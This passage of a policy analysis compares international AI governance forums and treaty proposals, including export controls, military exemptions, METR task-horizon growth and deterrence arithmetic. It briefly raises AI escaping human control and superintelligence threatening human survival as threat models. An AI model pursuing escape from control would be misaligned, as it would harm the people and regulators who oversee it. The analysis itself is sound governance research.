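The last condition could apply to an escaped agent more easily than the AI Act's, because it depends on the possible harm, not on the kind of test the developer planned. The defence exemption was hardly open to negotiation because, as the European Commission (2025) notes, it follows the Council of Europe's Statute, which has kept defence out of the organisation's work since 1949.

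The United Nations' scientific panel on AI and its annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance have a narrower exemption. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits their activities to "the non-military domain". The resolution does not exclude national security as such, so it is unclear whether the panel could study a civilian intelligence agency's use of AI.

| Use of the same model | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention, once in force | UN panel and Dialogue |
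|---|---|---|---|
| A company tests it before release | Mostly outside | Outside unless the testing could harm rights | Inside |
| A public hospital uses it to prioritise emergency patients | Inside, with strict duties from December 2027 | Inside | Inside |
| An intelligence agency uses it only for national security | Outside | Each state may decide | Unclear |
| An army uses it to plan an operation | Outside | Outside | Outside |

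### One model from training to military planning

Suppose a large American company wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in Malaysia. It needs about 9,300 chips for 100 days, if each is rated at 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at half that speed. It rents them from a Malaysian data-centre company, whose supplier must first obtain an American export licence. BIS, the American export control office, learns who is buying the chips, where they will go and who will rent them. It does not learn what the chips will compute, and they could produce this one model or twenty models of 10^25 FLOP each.

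Other officials receive different information. If the company intends to sell the model in the EU, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Under California's act, it must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model. No rule combines these records, so officials who know about the chips may be unaware of the risks.

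Before release, the American and British AI institutes test the model under agreements with the developer. They might find that it can break into a simulated corporate network. The institutes and the developer would see the full results, and the public might get a summary. The American institute and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, but a worrying result does not automatically affect the chip licence. The EU's AI Office does not automatically receive the result either. The result also applies only to the version tested, and the developer may train the model further before selling it.

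Once the company releases the model in Europe, the EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models apply in full. The AI Office can demand documents, test the model and impose fines. Businesses that build products on the model receive information about its abilities and limits, but not the confidential test results. Because the AI Office has to protect trade secrets, foreign governments usually learn little beyond what the company publishes.

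A contractor for a European defence ministry then adapts the model for military planning by training it further on classified plans and connecting it to maps, intelligence reports and fuel records. The tool suggests routes and ranks possible targets, and officers decide which to attack. This system falls outside the AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and the UN panel's mandate. It also falls outside the Geneva talks' description of autonomous weapons, because people choose the targets and other equipment attacks them.

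Humanitarian law still binds the officers, and military lawyers may review the tool if their government regards it as a means or method of warfare. The ministry also has a strong reason to test the tool, since a bad plan could kill its own soldiers, and its tests may be stricter than a civilian regulator's. But only the ministry and its contractor see the results. The earlier civilian tests are no longer a reliable guide, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards or change its accuracy. Outsiders cannot compare the two versions to see whether this has happened.

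Information can also fail to pass from the military to the developer. If a fault in the original model makes the planning tool repeatedly show bridges that do not exist, the ministry has no duty under the AI Act to report the problem. The developer may therefore never learn of the fault, which also affects civilian emergency services. The developer keeps its duties for the original model, since the military exemption mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. It is less clear which duties would apply to a model made only for armies.

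If the ministry lends its tool to a civilian agency to plan evacuations during a flood, the AI Act applies to that use. The agency then has to make sure the tool complies, which may be difficult because much of the evidence about how it was built and tested is classified.

### Where the main bodies overlap

No existing body could follow this model through every stage. The table compares eight forums. It lists the EU as a participant only where the EU takes part in its own name or through most of its member states.

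| Body | US | China | Russia | India | EU | Role of companies | Decision rule | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Observer | No formal role | Consensus | Main sessions public, consultations private |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Observer | Join the discussions | Makes no binding decisions | Mostly public |
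| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signed | No | No | No | Ratified | Consulted during drafting | Parties have yet to adopt rules | States drafted the text in private |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Most member states | Advise their own governments | Consensus | Private |
| ISO and IEC subcommittee SC 42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through national bodies | Employees help write drafts | Two-thirds majority, with a limit on votes against | Drafts mostly private, standards for sale |
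| International network of AI institutes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Supply models, but are not members | Voluntary projects | Publishes methods, withholds sensitive data |
| US–China AI dialogue | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No formal role | Both must agree | Private |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not named as a founder | Yes | Yes | Not named as a founder | Not named as a founder | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

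Only three of these forums include all four of the United States, China, Russia and India. The weapons talks have no agreed tests, the Global Dialogue excludes military AI, and the standards subcommittee cannot decide what states may do with a model. The network of institutes has the most practical experience of testing frontier models across borders, but three of the four countries do not belong to it.

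The newest organisation is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among them. Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries also signed, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026).

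The organisation will be based in Shanghai and aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its founders have not yet shown how it will do this, and the announcement mentioned no tests, inspections or limits on military use. For now, the organisation is better evidence of China's diplomatic support than of a new way to control risks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, which suggests he did not see the organisation as a rival to the UN's work.

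### Choosing a convenient forum

Governments can favour whichever forum has the members, voting rule or mandate that suits them. The United States opposed the UN's scientific panel, but it works with allies in the network of institutes and talks to China directly. China is outside that network and has founded its own organisation. Russia could block supporters of a weapons treaty in Geneva, so they took their case to the General Assembly, where Russia has no veto.

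States also shape a forum's mandate before it begins work. The explicit limit to non-military AI appeared in the third revision of the UN resolution, published on 24 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly adopted the resolution two months later. Leaving out military AI probably made agreement easier, because governments did not have to expose their armed forces to independent scientific review. The Assembly then arranged separate exchanges on military AI, but diplomats at those meetings cannot ask the panel to assess the evidence.

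The EU has treated the Council of Europe's convention in a similar way. Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet to discuss how to apply it. According to an EU text on joining the convention, published by EU Monitor, the Commission should take no position at these meetings on AI that protects national security, because that subject is the member states' responsibility. Member states could raise it themselves if they joined, but none had ratified the convention by September 2026.

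A government can also gain some credit from a treaty before accepting its full obligations. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member, ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported that no one else had ratified it as of that September.

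In an analysis described by Portfolio, the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Signing has some legal effect, because a signatory should not defeat a treaty's purpose before deciding whether to ratify it. Ratification can be slow without bad faith, since parliaments need time to approve a treaty and change national law.

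### Who has the information and the staff

American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the UN panel findings reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. Most governments therefore depend on foreign companies for information about the models their citizens use. Australia learned of the Medicare incident only when OpenAI reported it. The EU can require foreign developers to provide documents because they want to sell in its large market, but a small country that threatened to exclude them would have much less influence.

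The Council of Europe's convention would do little to change this. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each party may choose whether to apply the convention's principles to other private companies or take "other appropriate measures". This flexibility helped countries with different legal systems agree on a text. However, in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the exemption of most private activity to limit the convention's effect.

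Poorer states may be unable to check the information even if they receive it. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports the panel's warning that many developing countries depend on AI they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt. They lack specialists, data and computing power. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for all other countries combined.

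Every new forum also takes up officials' time. If following one forum properly took 20 working days a year, including preparation, a ministry following the weapons talks, the Global Dialogue, the standards subcommittee and China's organisation would need 80 days, or more than a third of one specialist's working year. A large country can send a different team to each, but a small one may have to choose between them or send a diplomat who has not followed the technical work. Its right to vote then gives it little influence over the text.

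### How far AI could move during a two-year mandate

Guterres wanted states to finish a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Instead, the expert group has two more years to develop an instrument. One way to judge that delay is to compare it with how fast the tasks AI can complete are getting longer.

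METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures this length by how long a skilled person would need for the same task. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. If this length keeps doubling every four months, then

growth over two years = 2^(24 ÷ 4) = 2^6 = 64

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Sixty-four times that is 1,024 hours, or about half a year of full-time work.

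The four-month figure has support from more than one organisation, though their estimates are not fully independent. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gave 4.2 months for METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in rapid progress, wrote of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The choice of period makes a great difference:

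| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.2 | About 290 times |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 196 days | 3.7 | About 13 times |

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered some recent results by up to 20 per cent. If the horizon doubles every four months, that is less than six weeks of progress, so it hardly affects the calculation. A larger problem is that METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could confirm a horizon of 1,024 hours today. The trend could also slow before any model reaches that horizon.

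The tasks are also mostly in software and similar fields, where testers can score the result. A 64-fold rise in their length would not make a model 64 times as dangerous, and it would be weak evidence of how well a drone distinguishes a soldier from a farmer. The calculation is most relevant to agents that write code, break into networks or plan operations. Even at the slowest rate in the table, these agents could take on tasks 13 times as long before the experts' mandate ends. A rule that someone must be able to stop a weapon could still work after such a change, but a list of approved tests would probably need revision before it took effect.

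Civilian diplomacy is not much faster. UN members agreed to create the scientific panel in September 2024, and it published its first, preliminary report 21 months later.

### The case for several bodies

Some overlap is useful because a dispute in one forum does not have to stop work in the others. When Russia blocked additions to the Wassenaar lists, other members adopted similar controls at home. American and Chinese engineers kept writing standards during the 20 months when China suspended the two countries' maritime safety talks. If one organisation handled all these subjects, a dispute over Taiwan or Ukraine could interrupt work on all of them.

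Separate bodies can also suit different kinds of work. A standards committee needs companies' knowledge, but a government would not want companies in the room when it discusses military secrets. The Global Dialogue brings companies, academics and campaigners together with governments, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Poorer countries can usefully raise problems at such an open meeting, but it is unsuitable for examining a classified planning tool. Several bodies can also try different methods, and governments can later adopt whichever works best.

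These advantages are real for civilian AI, where one regulator may notice another's mistake. They are much smaller for the military planning tool in the example. The AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and the UN panel all leave it out, so three sets of rules give no more protection than one. Another general forum with the same exemption would not help. A military body with a narrow mandate might help if civilian institutes could send it test results without receiving classified information in return.

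## Proposals that join standards, verification and trade

Few of the agreements described so far combine a clear rule, evidence that states follow it and a penalty for those that don't. Researchers have published designs for AI agreements that try to combine all three. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body to certify countries whose AI regulation meets a shared standard. Its members would restrict trade with uncertified countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt work towards AI far more capable than people. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a limit on training and examines when that limit should end.

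### What a penalty has to achieve

Suppose that two states, A and B, each decide whether to hold back on AI or race ahead. Higher scores are better:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Both states do better if both hold back than if both race. But if B holds back, A can raise its score from 3 to 4 by racing. An agreement has to remove that temptation. If inspectors catch a violation with probability q, and the penalty costs the violator P points, a lone racer can expect a score of 4 − q × P. Holding back pays at least as well when

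q × P ≥ 1

The fewer violations inspectors catch, the heavier the penalty must be. It must be at least 2 if they catch half of all violations, and at least 5, which is more than the racer's whole score, if they catch one in five.

If the other state discovers the violation, it can impose part of the penalty by racing too. The violator's score then falls from 4 to 1, so this threat deters cheating if the chance of detection is at least one in three. The threat works only if the other state can still catch up, and carrying it out leaves both states racing.

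Penalties are harder to apply when both states are already racing. In theory the same rule still works, since a state that races would expect 1 − q × P, which is no better than the 0 it gets by holding back. But neither state has much reason to punish the other for something it is doing itself. If no one else imposes a penalty, P is zero, and each state prefers racing, which scores 1, to holding back alone. Joint racing and joint restraint are then both stable, so the two states have to switch together.

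An outside enforcer would need to be able to hurt both sides. For the United States and China, the candidates include the EU, where companies from both countries want to sell, and the countries that make chipmaking equipment. Each would lose trade by acting and might wait for the others to go first.

The scores are invented, and much of the dispute about AI is over what they should be. If a lone racer could expect 10 instead of 4, q × P would have to be at least 7. If the racer would probably lose control of its system and destroy everyone, its score would be far below zero, and a government that believed this would hold back without any penalty. Scher and colleagues take roughly this view and call the incentive to cheat illusory.

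The three designs rely on very different penalties:

| | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Regulate civilian frontier AI to a shared standard | Prevent superintelligence and keep training below 10^24 FLOP | Keep training below an agreed limit |
| Evidence | Audits of national laws and regulators | Chip monitoring, inspections, interviews and intelligence | Left to other proposals |
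| Penalty | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Mainly damage to reputation |
| Exit | No set procedure, but a country that leaves loses its certificate | 12 months' notice and surrender of large groups of chips | Five-year term, or 4 months' notice in extraordinary circumstances |
| Hardest assumption | The largest markets agree on a standard and join | American and Chinese leaders come to fear human extinction | States value their reputation more than a lead in AI |

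### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify governments rather than companies. Its auditors would check whether a country had put the shared standard into law and whether its regulator could enforce it. One possible standard would require each country to license training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the companies that do the most training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Developers would describe their data, hardware and training methods to the national regulator before starting a run. Data centres could not rent chips to an unlicensed company.

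Having an international organisation audit national regulators protects secrets better than having it inspect companies, because only the home regulator inspects the companies directly. Small countries without specialists could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. The drawback is that auditors would learn about models only indirectly. They could confirm that a regulator had staff and legal powers, but they might not notice that it overlooked violations by a company its government favoured.

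Members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips and models to them. In a stricter version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. This partly settles who applies the penalty, since a government that declined to punish others would lose its own market access. But if a very large market left, every remaining member would have to cut off AI trade with it or give up its certificate. Trager and colleagues accept that losing a few key markets could weaken or end the agreement.

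The import rule would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can't tell by examining a car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Timber auditors deal with a similar problem by tracing wood through the records of each company that handles it. Software is harder to trace because people can copy it freely and use it from another country.

The largest obstacle is the standard. The proposal assumes that the leading AI countries are already building their own regulators, but the United States still has no federal law comparable to the EU's AI Act. Under a strict standard, the United States would fail its first audit, even though it has the most advanced AI companies. The proposal also leaves out military AI, which its authors expect to take longer.

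### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. The upper limit is low by current standards, since they estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much compute. People could keep using existing models.

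The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would need about five years to reach the draft's upper limit on training computation. More efficient methods could still undermine that limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, or 243-fold in five years. Their draft would therefore also ban some research on AI algorithms. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations.

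Under the draft treaty, a state would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council. But the Council decides by consensus and at first has only two members, the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a suspected state cannot refuse an inspection. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries everything the treaty's technical staff learn and by letting each run its own verification effort. It also promises asylum to whistleblowers.

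Penalties start with closer monitoring, the loss of chips and economic sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities, including those of a state that never joined. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack afterwards. The threat of attack makes P very large in theory, but it is doubtful that anyone would bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

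The draft cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. Inspectors lost access to the sites because of those strikes, and a strike on a data centre could destroy the records that would show how the chips had been used.

A state may leave the proposed agreement after 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This is much stricter than the exit rule in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left in 2003 before testing a weapon in 2006. Complying would mean giving up most of a country's AI industry, so a government that had decided to race would probably ignore the procedure.

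The treaty depends on leaders in Washington and Beijing accepting that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist and suggest starting with transparency measures. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more, assuming that AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey is good evidence that the fear is common among specialists, but most respondents gave a lower figure, and nobody knows how to calculate the true risk.

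### Deciding when a limit should end

The draft treaty would last until the danger had passed, and it lists possible signs of this, such as a years-long record of solving the problem of controlling AI. Finke looks at how governments could recognise that moment. He surveyed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate and found none that defines an achievement that would end it. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early.

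Each way of deciding when the limit ends has a weakness. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it has no connection to how dangerous AI is, and companies can spend the wait preparing to resume. A period without AI incidents might show only that the weaker models allowed under the limit were safe. Requiring such a period would also give anyone who wanted to prolong the limit a reason to cause an incident. A council of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its authority to decide.

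Finke recommends a combination in which the limit would run for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. An extension would need agreement, so a government that wanted to resume training could refuse and wait for the limit to expire.

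A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a state outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to compete. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and it is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. A short period reassures governments that fear being trapped in the agreement, but it gives other members little time to react if one prepares in secret and then gives notice.

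In his paper, Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, that no party can switch off another's chips, and that a violator mainly loses reputation. He calls this case deliberately pessimistic. In the example above, a loss of reputation worth 1.25 points would deter cheating only if inspectors caught at least 80 per cent of violations. A loss worth less than 1 point would not be enough even if they caught every violation.

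### What the precedents achieved

Trager and colleagues base their design partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results. The agency cannot ground an aircraft, but national regulators can refuse landing rights to airlines from a country with poor oversight. After ICAO flagged a serious concern about Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand created a new regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017.

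Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried far more passengers. ICAO deserves only part of the credit, since aircraft, radar and pilot training improved greatly, and 1944 was a war year. Its audits work partly because countries get help as well as criticism. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO staff to train officials there. Governments also agree on what counts as an accident, but not on what counts as a dangerous AI model.

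The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 without a treaty. It assesses countries' laws against money laundering and whether officials enforce them, then publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere check customers from listed countries more closely, which makes payments slower and more expensive. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average.

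The pressure has changed laws. Trager and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But they note that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so nobody can say how much it has fallen. Certification could have the same result in AI, with many more countries passing licensing laws but little evidence that models had become safer.

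The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most successful of the three precedents. Its parties banned imports of the main chemicals from countries outside the treaty from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. A country that stayed out therefore couldn't trade these chemicals with most of the world unless it could show that it was following the rules anyway. Every UN member had joined by 2009, and the parties have phased out almost 99 per cent of the restricted chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

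Trade limits were only part of the reason the Montreal Protocol worked. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and were developing substitutes to sell. Poorer countries received money and ten more years to comply. Monitoring stations could detect banned emissions in the air without the permission of the country responsible. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned chemical, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell soon afterwards. AI rules would lack two of these advantages, because an illegal training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere and a more capable model has no harmless substitute.

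The ozone treaty ran into the same problem as the proposed import rule for AI. Its parties considered banning goods that were made with ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer contained them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The same reasoning suggests that an AI agreement should restrict chips and direct access to models, but not ordinary goods designed with AI.

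Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to produce the intended effects. This supports the general idea of trade penalties but doesn't prove that the penalties caused the success, because governments may be more willing to accept them in treaties they already want to keep.

### Governments and companies in autumn 2026

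Some heads of AI companies have called for slower AI development more openly than the governments that would have to negotiate it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

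Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited Meta's delay of a model as evidence that a company could act alone.

Embedded evaluators could supply evidence for a future agreement, but a company's promise to admit them does not limit its training. Finke notes that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible.

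President Trump rejected a slowdown two weeks after Amodei's essay. According to CBS News, he told reporters on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. He put the American lead at between one and two years. Finke uses an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lead has averaged about seven months since 2023. The difference affects the incentive example, because a president who believes he has a long lead will expect more from racing alone. Trump's "joint guardrails" with China may not restrict training at all.

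China has supported cooperation in more general terms, but neither the incident channel nor its new international organisation commits it to limiting training. A freeze at today's level would preserve the American lead, though a country that is behind also gains if the leader stops.

The EU has shown the most interest in a global deal. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of a renewed push after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the Commission, saw cooperation with Congress as an opening for talks on how to govern AI worldwide, though she warned that it would be slow. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The EU has warned that competition is pushing powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing,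 which is a stronger argument for a shared standard than for a complete halt.

Congress can give only limited help. The president negotiates treaties, and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. Congress controls foreign trade, so it could write the export rules for a certification scheme itself, but Trump could veto the law.

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to support it. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers report about their computing use and test results. Verification would be useful even without a global agreement, because the EU already has the legal power to demand this information.

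### Would trade law allow it?

Certification would treat imports differently depending on their country of origin, which world trade rules generally forbid. Trager and colleagues reply that the rules allow exceptions for protecting life and health and for essential security. A government relying on the health exception would have to show that its restriction contributed to safety and that no reasonably available alternative would restrict trade less.

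Trade law is more likely to shape an AI certification scheme than to prevent one. The United States once banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the ban was applied, partly because other countries had to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that recognised other comparably effective methods. The dispute suggests that an AI certificate would be easier to defend if countries could meet the standard in different ways, which the proposal by Trager and colleagues allows.

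### Would it concentrate power?

The draft treaty gives most authority to two governments. The Executive Council can amend the text by consensus, while the other parties can only recommend changes. The treaty would also give governments new powers to monitor computing, question researchers and punish forbidden research. An authoritarian state could use these powers against its critics.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since superintelligence under human control could give one to ten people unrivalled power. They propose to keep the new powers narrow, open and controlled by several countries. The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it is decades away or impossible, the surveillance would do much less good but could still be abused. A fixed term like Finke's would help, because governments would have to justify the powers again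 after five years.

Certification spreads power more widely because each country keeps its own regulator, but countries with large markets would still have the most influence over the standard. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and others for the rest. Advanced states might refuse to join without reserved seats, but those seats would let the countries with the most to hide help decide what auditors may see.

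### What about states outside the agreement?

A limit that covers only some countries may only change who is ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, another might catch up in a couple of years. A country outside the limit could also invite companies and researchers who wanted to escape the rules.

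Members can best respond to outsiders by restricting their supply of chips. Outsiders depend on a few countries for advanced chips and the machines that make them, so an export ban would slow them down, much as the Montreal Protocol cut off supplies to non-members. The ban would weaken over time, because outsiders would keep the chips they already had and better methods would let them do more with each one. A very isolated state might also accept the loss of trade, as North Korea has done to keep its nuclear weapons.

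Penalties are also a poor way to attract countries with little AI industry to lose. The Future of Life Institute expects many of them to make their participation depend on a share of AI's benefits. Members could offer them money and extra time, as poorer countries received under the Montreal Protocol, along with access to approved models and computing power. That would cost the leading states something, but it would leave companies fewer places to train a model beyond the limit.
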